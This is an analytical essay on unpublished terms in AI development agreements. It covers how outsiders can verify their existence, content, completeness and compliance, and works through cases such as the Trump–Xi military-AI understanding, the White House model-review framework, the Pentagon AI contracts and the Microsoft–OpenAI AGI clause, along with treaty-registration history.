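# Undisclosed terms in AI development agreements: verification, breach and third-party custody

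## What an undisclosed term is and what there is to verify

Governments and companies that build advanced AI systems can agree to restrict how they build them. An undisclosed term is a commitment in such an agreement that the parties have not published. Outsiders may not know that the term exists, and may be unable to tell when a party breaks it. Lawyers and historians can study a long record of secret commitments between states, but research on verifying AI agreements is only a few years old and mostly assumes that whoever checks a rule can read it.

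### Agreements on frontier AI

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day across many tasks. Because that standard changes as the field advances, it is harder to write into a rule than a quantity. The quantity usually used is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model by adjusting its internal parameters on data. *California SB 53* (2025), a state statute on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

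An AI development agreement commits two or more parties to limits or duties in how they train or release frontier models. The parties may be states, developers, or a government and the developers under its jurisdiction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists possible rules, including regular tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt on any model that poses unmanageable security risks, and limits on models specialised for military use. The simplest rule to state is a ceiling on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it as one of three test cases, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) builds on a ceiling that the signatories raise in steps as agreed conditions are met.

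Suppose two developers publish a pledge to limit the compute used in their training runs, but keep in a sealed annex the maximum number of operations either may use to train one model. Anyone can see that there is a limit, but only the two developers know what it is.

### The forms a hidden term can take

The sealed number is a secret annex, which is a written, unpublished part of an agreement whose main text is public. A side letter is a separate document between the same parties that adds to the main text, interprets it or waives some of it. A classified text is one that secrecy law forbids its holders to disclose, and it may be a whole agreement rather than part of one. An oral understanding is an agreement the parties have spoken but not written down.

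The boundaries between these forms are not sharp in practice. *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017) describes "ancillary texts" that form a package with a primary text, though their exact relation to it may be ambiguous. In one of its cases, the agreement on Japanese immigration that the United States and Japan reached under Theodore Roosevelt, the terms were spread across a long series of diplomatic correspondence, with no single document setting them out.

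Keeping a term secret does not weaken it in law when the agreement is between states. Azaria's *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* draws on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, in one instrument or several related ones. An annex or side letter can meet that definition, though an oral understanding cannot, and the definition does not require publication. Azaria adds that if the parties later agree on how to read their treaty, an interpreter must take that agreement into account even if it has never been made public. A pledge between two private developers is not a treaty, so these rules do not apply to it, but the practical risk is the same because a side letter could redefine "training run" without changing the public text.

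### Why parties hide terms

Secret commitments are an ordinary part of diplomacy. In *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, Deeks (2017) estimates that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, and thinks that non-binding ones are probably much more common. She gives five reasons for secret agreements, which fall into three broad groups.

Some terms contain secrets that the parties have good reason to protect. Publishing a commitment to share intelligence from a classified source would defeat the commitment's purpose, and two nuclear powers may be willing to discuss the nature and number of their weapons only in private. AI developers also have secrets, and Baker and colleagues count model weights, algorithms and training data among the most sensitive. A compute limit is less sensitive than these, but it could still give competitors some idea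 of how large a model the signatories expected to build.

Domestic politics is another motive for secrecy. A government may fear that its public would reject the commitment, or its partner may fear looking weak. Donaldson recounts that in the immigration case, the American government at first wanted a treaty with Senate approval, which would have exposed the Japanese government to criticism at home for surrendering rights it held under an earlier treaty.

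The remaining motive is to hide the term from the people it would harm or the authorities who would forbid it. During the First World War, states used secret treaties to draw others into the fighting and to divide the spoils in advance. Two AI developers could in principle use a sealed text to divide customers between them, or to drop a safety measure that both found expensive.

It is hard to know how often secrecy serves this last purpose. Deeks finds that most of the secret American commitments that have come to light fit the norms of the UN Charter, at least as the United States has traditionally read them. She concedes that this sample is weak, since the worst commitments may have stayed hidden. In her essay *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, she allows that a state might want both the short-term gain from a secret deal and the long-term benefit of appearing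 law-abiding. An outsider can therefore learn little about the motive behind a term from the fact that it is secret.

### Existence, content, completeness, compliance

Someone verifying an undisclosed term may want to confirm that it exists, what it says, that there are no others, or that the parties comply with it. Confirming one of these does not always confirm the others.

There is a clear precedent for disclosing that an agreement exists without disclosing its terms. In September 1920 France and Belgium concluded a military accord and then exchanged letters approving it. As Donaldson documents, the League of Nations' treaty series included the letters but not the accord. Eric Drummond, who headed the League's Secretariat, concluded that his office had to assume that the accord contained nothing contrary to the League's Covenant, and to rely on the "pledged word" of the two governments.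 California has since applied the same separation to a different kind of document. Its statute lets AI developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

Official records do not settle whether an agreement exists either. States register a treaty by lodging it with the United Nations Secretariat, which publishes it under Article 102 of the UN Charter. Azaria shows that the register is a poor guide both to what is an agreement and to what is not. The Secretariat has registered unilateral declarations, which are not agreements. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice refused to infer from Qatar's late registration of some disputed minutes that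 Qatar had not thought them an agreement.

Completeness is the hardest of the four, because it is a claim that something is absent. The League's Secretariat saw the difficulty in 1920, when it suggested that states deposit each treaty with a statement that the text "represents the full contents of the Treaty or Engagement". The suggestion was sensible, but such a statement is another promise from the people whose candour is in doubt. Nuclear inspection goes further, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has, according to IAEA (2013), both the right and the obligation to verify the "correctness and completeness" of what states declare under comprehensive safeguards agreements. IAEA (2022) accordingly lists detecting undeclared material anywhere in a state as a separate objective from detecting the diversion of declared material, and promises credible rather than absolute assurance.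 Baker and colleagues, who started from an IAEA framework, similarly divide verification for AI into checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

The parallel with hidden terms is limited, because uranium and AI chips are physical things that inspectors can count or trace through supply chains, while an extra promise may exist only in two people's memories. Baker and colleagues also observe that a cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so a verification scheme is about as good as its weakest part. Applied to terms, this means that close scrutiny of a known annex gives the parties a reason to put anything embarrassing somewhere else.

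Finally, compliance concerns the developers' conduct. In the sealed-limit example, suppose an outsider learns that one developer has used 3 × 10^27 operations on a model. Without knowing the number in the annex, the outsider cannot tell whether this is a breach. If both developers have trained only small models for a year, they may be honouring a limit, or they may be short of chips. A trusted inspector could certify that both had stayed under the sealed number. This would establish compliance but not the content of the term, and the certificate would be worth little if the limit were higher than either developer could ever reach. Even the number alone would not settle the content, because a limit that counts only the original training run permits a good deal more than one that also counts fine-tuning, as California's does.

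### Secret from whom

A term can be secret from the public, from rivals, or from the monitor (whoever checks conduct), and the practical differences between these cases are large.

Secrecy from the public alone is common and fairly easy to manage. Large developers must send the State of California periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and the state exempts those assessments from its public records law. Secrecy from rivals is harder, because facts that look harmless may reveal sensitive ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since even the location or capacity of computing equipment could reveal strategically sensitive information. Most technical work on AI verification addresses this problem. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to mean protection against unauthorised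 access, and they treat narrow access for checking compliance with the rules as authorised.

Keeping a limit secret from the monitor can prevent verification. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. In compute accounting, one method they describe, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to allow a violation. A monitor who does not know the limit cannot assess that last step, because they cannot tell how many chip-hours a violation would take.

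The monitor could partly get round this by measuring each developer's compute and reporting the figure to the other developer, which would compare it with the annex. The monitor might be a visiting inspector or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company). This works well enough for the two parties, but if one of them later complains of a breach, the monitor can testify only to how much compute the other used, not to whether it was too much.

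### When a party keeps a hidden promise

Whether this matters depends on why parties keep their word. A simple condition, stated for one party facing one decision, brings out the part that outsiders play. The party complies if its expected loss from a breach exceeds its gain:

p(B + qA) > G

Here G is what the party gains by breaking the term, and p is the chance that its partner detects the breach. B is the loss that the partner can then impose by its own means, for instance by abandoning the limit itself. The partner can prove a detected breach to outsiders with probability q. A is the audience cost, which is the loss a party suffers when outsiders learn that it broke its word. The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibilities that a party caught cheating loses its gain and that a party cares about more than average outcomes.

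This example uses illustrative values of G = 10, p = 0.5, B = 12 and A = 20, in arbitrary units. Nobody has measured their equivalents for an AI agreement. If the partner can prove nothing to outsiders, q = 0 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is less than 10, so the party cheats. If the partner can prove a breach four times in five, q = 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.5 × (12 + 16) = 14, so the party complies. The party complies once q exceeds 0.4. If q stayed at zero, the partner would have to raise its chance of detection above 0.83, or its own power to punish above 20, to secure compliance.

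Finke considers an agreement between states that have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. In the condition above, this means that B is small and A accounts for most of the loss. If B is zero in the example, even certain proof yields an expected loss of only 10, which equals the gain.

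Hiding a term affects q most directly, and q depends on all four questions. To convince outsiders, the wronged developer must show that the annex exists, what limit it sets, and that its partner's training run exceeded that limit. Because the partner can reply that a side letter raised the limit, the developer must also show that the terms it presents are complete. If the developer has a 0.8 chance of proving each of these four points, independently of the others, q is about 0.41 and the expected loss is about 10.1, which is still just enough to make the partner comply.

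There are four main positions on how to handle hidden terms. The first is to publish everything, so that outsiders can compare conduct with the text and a breach damages the offender's reputation. The second is to rely on private credibility, on the view that the partner's watchfulness and power to retaliate are enough even if no outsider is watching. The third is to lodge the terms, possibly in escrow, with a custodian outside the agreement, a person or body that must disclose them when an agreed condition is met, such as a finding of breach or a set date. The fourth is to use cryptography, chiefly a cryptographic commitment, which is a short published value that fixes the hidden text so that the parties can reveal it later but cannot change it.

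## Hidden terms in AI agreements so far

Four AI arrangements are known to have terms that the parties have kept wholly or partly unpublished. There is one between the presidents of the United States and China, one between the White House and leading developers, one between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers, and one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and from the parties themselves, who usually had a reason to present the terms in a particular way.

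### The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from Bessent's interview.

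Bessent described the agreement in three ways that amount to different rules, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. Suppose a general orders an offensive, during which a drone selects and destroys a truck without asking anyone. The strike breaks the first rule but probably not the second, and it does not break the third because a human launched the operation. The word "involved" is also unclear, since it could mean approving every strike or only switching the system on.

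Trump's remarks were vaguer. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference on 20 November and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The plural "guardrails" may mean that the presidents agreed on more than Bessent described, or Trump may have been speaking imprecisely.

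China's account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. It presents these as things Xi said the two countries should do, whereas it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. This is mild evidence that Beijing did not regard human control of military AI as an agreed result, or did not want to announce it as one. The report is not a denial of Bessent's account, because Xinhua published it the day before he spoke.

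Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answering a question at a daily briefing, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. A similar answer about Bessent's claim would largely settle whether the understanding exists, but Beijing does not seem to have given one. Governments have also put a narrower commitment of this kind in writing. The White House's published account of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2024 says that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

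Written texts can still leave doubt about what was agreed, as the two governments had shown in September 2026 after Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes what both texts said about AI. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese called it the "AI Dialogue". The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026", so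 a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

The two sides also differed over what to call AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese passage on the dialogue keeps "AI", and according to Reuters, Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is weaker than agreeing to adopt it. Neither difference matters much for safety. More importantly, Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. An outsider reading the two texts cannot tell whether the governments settled this privately or not at all.

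The September texts had a precedent in the two governments' accounts of their May summit. Liu compared those accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She found that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it, and called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". An unwritten understanding leaves governments even more room to disagree about what they promised than published accounts do.

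Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents had agreed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he had negotiated the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. But he presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to make it sound firm. There may be no written text. If the presidents only spoke, the best record is whatever notes their officials and interpreters took.

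Outsiders therefore have reasonable but one-sided evidence that the understanding exists, and a rough idea of what it contains. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether the reported contents are complete. Compliance is even harder to check, because neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and has no stated limit on how either country develops it. None of these reports describes a secret annex.

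### The White House framework for reviewing frontier models

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government powerful new models before releasing them. An official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to discuss it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

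The order is public, so outsiders knew in advance what the framework was for and who would apply it. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The order allows the government to classify the benchmarking process, the tests used to make that decision.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework's benchmarks and its thresholds for covering a model are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. Secrecy law protects the thresholds, so publishing them would require declassifying them. The White House could publish the unclassified framework at any time, and a company employee who described it to a reporter would not be disclosing classified information.

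OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin, though the White House would not say who had seen the finished text. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. It is unclear whether the companies that read the draft also know the classified thresholds. If they do not, a developer could join the arrangement without being able to tell for itself which of its models the government would want to see.

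Nolan's article, which draws on an unnamed source and on other outlets' reporting, gives the fullest description of the contents. Under the framework:

- A covered model is closed-source, meaning that its developer keeps the parameters private, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents risks to national security.
- Developers can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible.
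- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework, although some companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit them. The 30-day window is among the better-supported details because Constantin reported it separately. Axios is the source for the limit on employees' access, from which Nolan tentatively concludes that a developer might be unable to use its own model freely while the government examined it.

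The person familiar with the briefing added that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Even if the whole framework leaked, readers might still not know which models it covers. Some of the missing content may be in the classified thresholds, and some may not exist yet.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that on 10 September the framework was still unpublished and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to release it. There has been no sign of publication since, though nobody has announced that it will stay private permanently. The framework is separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that six companies signed on 29 September, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

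The government has confirmed that the framework exists, and reporters have established its outline. That outline may be incomplete, because the people who described it may have left out provisions they did not know about or did not want discussed. Even with the leaked details, compliance is hard to judge. If a company releases a new model on 1 November, an outsider can see the release date, but not whether the model was covered, whether the government received it, or how long the review took. Because the scheme is voluntary, withholding a model from review might not break any promise. The reports establish that the companies agreed to the arrangement in general, but not that each promised to submit every covered model.

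### The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers

The US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The department and the companies announced the contracts but did not publish them. The contracts mostly govern how the companies will supply AI and how the military may use it. They do not limit how the companies train their models, but they include some development work, because the companies agreed to build prototypes of military AI tools.

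The hidden wording became a public issue in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use the company's models for either purpose, but they objected to a supplier limiting lawful military operations. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording contained a compromise but also legal language that would let the military disregard it.

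Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what a draft clause meant, and few people outside the negotiation could read it. Anthropic's complaint was sound if the clause prohibited surveillance but allowed exceptions whenever the Pentagon thought them necessary, while the Pentagon had the better case if the exceptions were narrow. Journalists could report each side's description of the clause but could not check either description against the text.

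On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In March, Anthropic went to court over the designation. Biddle (2026) observed in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept) that the falling-out took place largely in public but depended on a contract that had remained hidden.

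OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the night of the break with Anthropic, and published excerpts the next day. The excerpts allowed the military to use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That restriction depends on rules outside the contract. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later loosened them. OpenAI did not release the surrounding clauses, which a reader would need to check that claim.

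Critics said that the excerpts left room for domestic surveillance. On 2 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted new wording that he said the two sides were adding to the agreement to prohibit intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Publishing the excerpts seems to have led to this change, since outsiders found a weakness in them and the parties amended the contract within days. The hidden part received no such scrutiny. The public learned of the change only because OpenAI chose to announce it, and OpenAI might not have announced an amendment that weakened the contract.

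The Intercept obtained more of the record by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people request government documents. Biddle reported in September that the lawsuit, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped conduct, had produced more than 400 pages of paperwork from the four deals of July 2025 and later amendments. The prototypes were to cover warfighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making, and they became the basis of the tools that the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks. All four agreements also contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the military and the company share data with each other.

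The government had heavily redacted many of the documents. A redaction at least shows that text is hidden and roughly where it sits in the contract. A side letter that the government never handed over would leave no such trace. The release also included only one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

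These contracts are the best-documented case of a hidden AI agreement between a government and developers. They certainly exist, and outsiders can read a good part of their content in the government's own documents. The government is still releasing documents, so it is doubtful that the public record is complete. Outsiders mostly cannot see whether the parties comply, because the use of AI on a classified network is itself secret, and even a full copy of OpenAI's contract would not let a journalist check whether the military had kept to it.

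A lawsuit of this kind can succeed only when one party to the agreement is a public body covered by disclosure law. The Freedom of Information Act does not give anyone a right to see a contract between two private companies.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the definition of AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the partnership gave it a licence to OpenAI's technology. Unusually, the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's public charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said on its website that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that its commercial terms with Microsoft applied only to technology from before that point.

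Outsiders could therefore see the trigger, who would decide on it and its main consequence, but not how the contract defined it. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that documents showed the companies had agreed on a financial definition the year before. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

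A system can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose OpenAI built a system that did most office work better than people, while several rivals sold equally good systems at low prices. OpenAI's system might meet the charter's definition but never be able to earn $100 billion in profit. If the report was right, a member of the public who relied on the charter would have misjudged when Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology. The hidden definition changed the effect of the public commitment without changing its words, much as a side letter redefining "training run" would.

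OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025 that they had changed the arrangement. An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 in any case, and would cover models developed after AGI.

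The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI's board would otherwise have ruled on a question worth a great deal of money to OpenAI. But the announcement did not define AGI, name the panel's members or explain how the panel would reach a decision. Even if the public had learned that the experts had approved a declaration, it could not have checked their reasoning without knowing the standard they applied.

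The same announcement contained a term much closer to the sealed compute limit between two developers. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said these thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, but gave no figures. The following month, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told journalists that the earlier contract had also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train.

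The Microsoft–OpenAI contract is the clearest known example of an undisclosed limit on AI development. Microsoft accepted a ceiling on its own training for a time, and the public learned about it mainly from an executive explaining that it no longer applied. The purpose appears to have been commercial rather than to reduce risk. The contract still shows that developers can agree on a compute limit and keep the number private, though not that anyone outside the two companies could have detected a breach.

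The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive. Because these rights now depend on dates and amounts, a declaration of AGI appears to have lost most or all of its commercial effect. The companies did not say in their announcement whether the expert panel and the compute thresholds were dropped with the rest of the AGI clause or remain in the contract in some form.

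The companies themselves confirmed that the AGI clause and the thresholds existed. Outsiders knew the definition of AGI only through one news organisation's account of leaked documents, and they never learned what the thresholds were. It is doubtful that the public knows all the terms, because the parties have amended the contract repeatedly and described it in summaries. Nobody outside the companies could have verified compliance with the compute limit, though OpenAI had a commercial reason to watch for a breach.

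### What the cases have in common

The table sets out how far outsiders can answer each of the four questions about an undisclosed term.

| Agreement | Does it exist? | What does it say? | Is that everything? | Do the parties comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi understanding | Probably; one side has confirmed it | Roughly, in inconsistent wording | Unknown | Unknown |
| White House framework | Yes | In outline, from leaks | Unknown | Unknown |
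| Pentagon contracts | Yes | In part, from excerpts and redacted documents | Unknown | Mostly unknown |
| Microsoft–OpenAI terms | Yes | In part, without the compute figures | Unknown | Unknown |

Existence is the easiest of the four to establish, largely because the parties often want credit for reaching an agreement. Bessent presented the understanding with Xi as an achievement, and OpenAI used its excerpts to defend an unpopular contract. They had less reason to publish wording that might embarrass or restrict them later. Outsiders' knowledge of the content is therefore likely to be skewed towards what the parties were happy to show, except where a leak or a lawsuit has corrected it.

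None of the four arrangements gave an independent body the job of telling the public whether the parties were keeping the hidden terms. The expert panel came closest, but its task was to verify that OpenAI had reached AGI, and no public record shows that it ever did. Outsiders have been unable to confirm a breach of a hidden term in any of the cases. The parties may have kept their promises, or nobody may have been able to tell when they broke them.

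Four cases are too few to show how common hidden terms are in AI agreements, or how often parties break them. The sample is also biased, because it includes only agreements that an announcement, leak or lawsuit partly revealed, and omits any that both sides kept entirely secret. Deeks acknowledged the same bias in her sample of secret American commitments, but it is worse here because the sample is much smaller and nearly all of it dates from the past two years.

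The cases also differ from an agreement to restrain frontier AI. The Trump–Xi understanding and the Pentagon contracts mainly concern military use, and the White House framework concerns review before release. Only Microsoft and OpenAI are known to have agreed on a hidden limit to training, and they were business partners with an enforceable contract. No comparable limit between rival states has become public, so any assessment of how one would fare has to rely on older agreements about other subjects.

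## The case for publishing every term

People who want every term published usually begin by arguing that nobody can police a rule they have not read. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that objected when the White House kept private its framework for reviewing AI models. Carson argued that a rulebook restrains AI companies only if people outside them know the rules. He compared AI with banking, where outside auditors have to understand what counts as a violation.

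If only a few executives at a company know a sealed compute limit, an engineer who sees a training run exceed it has no reason to think anything is wrong. The executives would have to expose their own company to complain, and the other developer in the agreement may keep quiet to avoid a dispute with a business partner. Publishing the limit lets the engineer, rival firms and journalists recognise a breach, and most of them have less reason to keep quiet about it.

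Publication also makes a breach more damaging to a state's reputation. Deeks notes in *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* that scholars often explain treaty compliance by a state's wish to be known as a reliable partner. That explanation fails where nobody expects the treaty, or a violation of it, to become known.

Advocates also object that hidden terms deprive the public of any chance to reject them. Allen (2026) made this argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the White House framework. Allen complains that the administration set up its reviews without legislation, and that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The second claim goes beyond what outsiders know, since the framework is officially voluntary,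 but the public cannot tell how voluntary it is without reading it.

Secrecy can also favour insiders. A developer that has read the rules can prepare for a review from the start of a project, while others must guess. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and help them capture their regulator.

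Finally, outsiders who learn of one hidden term have reason to suspect that there are others. This suspicion also hurts honest parties, because a developer with no side letter can't easily prove that it has none.

### From open covenants to Article 102

The secret treaties of the First World War did much to strengthen the demand that governments publish their agreements. Soviet newspapers published the texts of the treaties in November 1917, and the Manchester Guardian began printing translations in December. In January 1918, US President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first among his Fourteen Points for a settlement. He later explained that he wanted to end secret agreements, not private negotiations.

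Article 18 of the League Covenant turned the demand into law. The article, as printed in the League of Nations' treaty series, required members to register every new treaty or "international engagement" with the Secretariat, which would publish it as soon as possible. No such engagement would "be binding until so registered".

The UN Charter kept the duty to register treaties but weakened the penalty. Under Article 102, a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before any UN organ, but the treaty still binds the parties.

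Suppose states A and B publish a treaty on AI training but put the compute limit in a secret annex, and B exceeds the limit. Under Article 18, read literally, B has broken no legal obligation, because the annex never became binding. Under Article 102, B has broken the law, but A cannot rely on the annex before the Security Council or the International Court of Justice, because both are UN organs. A could still go to a tribunal outside the UN system if B had accepted its jurisdiction, though the case might make the annex public. A could also retaliate by suspending some of its obligations to B.

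Article 18 looks like the stronger deterrent, because a state gains little from a secret promise that its partner can disown. It works best on states that distrust each other. Two allies that never intend to go to court can ignore it, because neither will argue that the annex is void.

The word "invoke" in Article 102 is also unclear. It might only stop a state from using an unregistered treaty to bring a case before the Court, or it might bar any claim under that treaty. On the broadest reading, a state could not even use the unregistered text to interpret a registered one. A side letter redefining "training run" would raise this problem, which the Court has not fully settled.

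The Court has been clearer that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. It held this in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where Qatar had taken six months to register the disputed minutes with the UN, over Bahrain's objection, and had never registered them with the Arab League.

In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the Court gave registration some weight. Kenya had registered a memorandum of understanding between the two countries, and Somalia did not protest for five years. The Court relied first on the memorandum's own terms to find that it was a treaty, but it also took Somalia's silence into account. One way to reconcile the two rulings is to treat registration as evidence only if the other party does not object to it.

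The cases also show that one state alone can register a text. Either party to a secret annex could therefore make the annex public once that party no longer benefited from the secrecy.

The registration rule covers little of what governments and companies have so far agreed about AI. It applies to treaties and other international agreements, so it excludes non-binding accords, contracts between companies, and arrangements between a government and its own developers. Three of the four AI arrangements known to have unpublished terms involve companies. The fourth, the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, may be only a political statement and may have no text to register.

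Governments cannot always escape the rule by giving a document a modest title. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece relied on a joint communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued in 1975. The Court ruled that whether the communiqué was an agreement depended on its terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. Applying that test, the Court found that the communiqué did not give it jurisdiction.

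### How secret treaties survived

Donaldson used public debates and foreign ministry archives to trace how secret treaties persisted after 1918, even in liberal democracies. Government lawyers play a large part in her account, as Deeks summarises it, and often pressed their governments to register treaties. In the British Foreign Office, the officials who sent treaty texts to Parliament took pride in the accuracy of their work and usually argued for registration.

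When ministers insisted on secrecy, the same lawyers tried to limit the violation by arguing, mostly without success, for narrow readings of which agreements needed registering. Britain and France published one part of some agreements and kept the rest in secret "technical" documents. Officials also made texts deliberately ambiguous about whether they were legally binding, which made it easier to justify not registering them.

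Splitting an agreement worked well for France and Belgium, which registered the letters approving their 1920 military accord but not the accord itself. Hansard (1920), the official record of the British Parliament, shows that an MP asked in November 1920 whether sending the League the letters without the text could count as registration. In December 1922 a minister confirmed that the text was still unpublished (Hansard, 1922).

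The matter was still open in 1930. That June the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, said that there might be unregistered treaties with military obligations, and that his government "must necessarily be unaware of their contents" (Hansard, 1930). He added that Article 18 made any such treaties invalid. In July another MP named the Franco-Belgian letters and two other agreements, and asked the government to seek an opinion from the Permanent Court of International Justice on whether a registered treaty had to be published in full to be valid. The government refused (Hansard, 1930).

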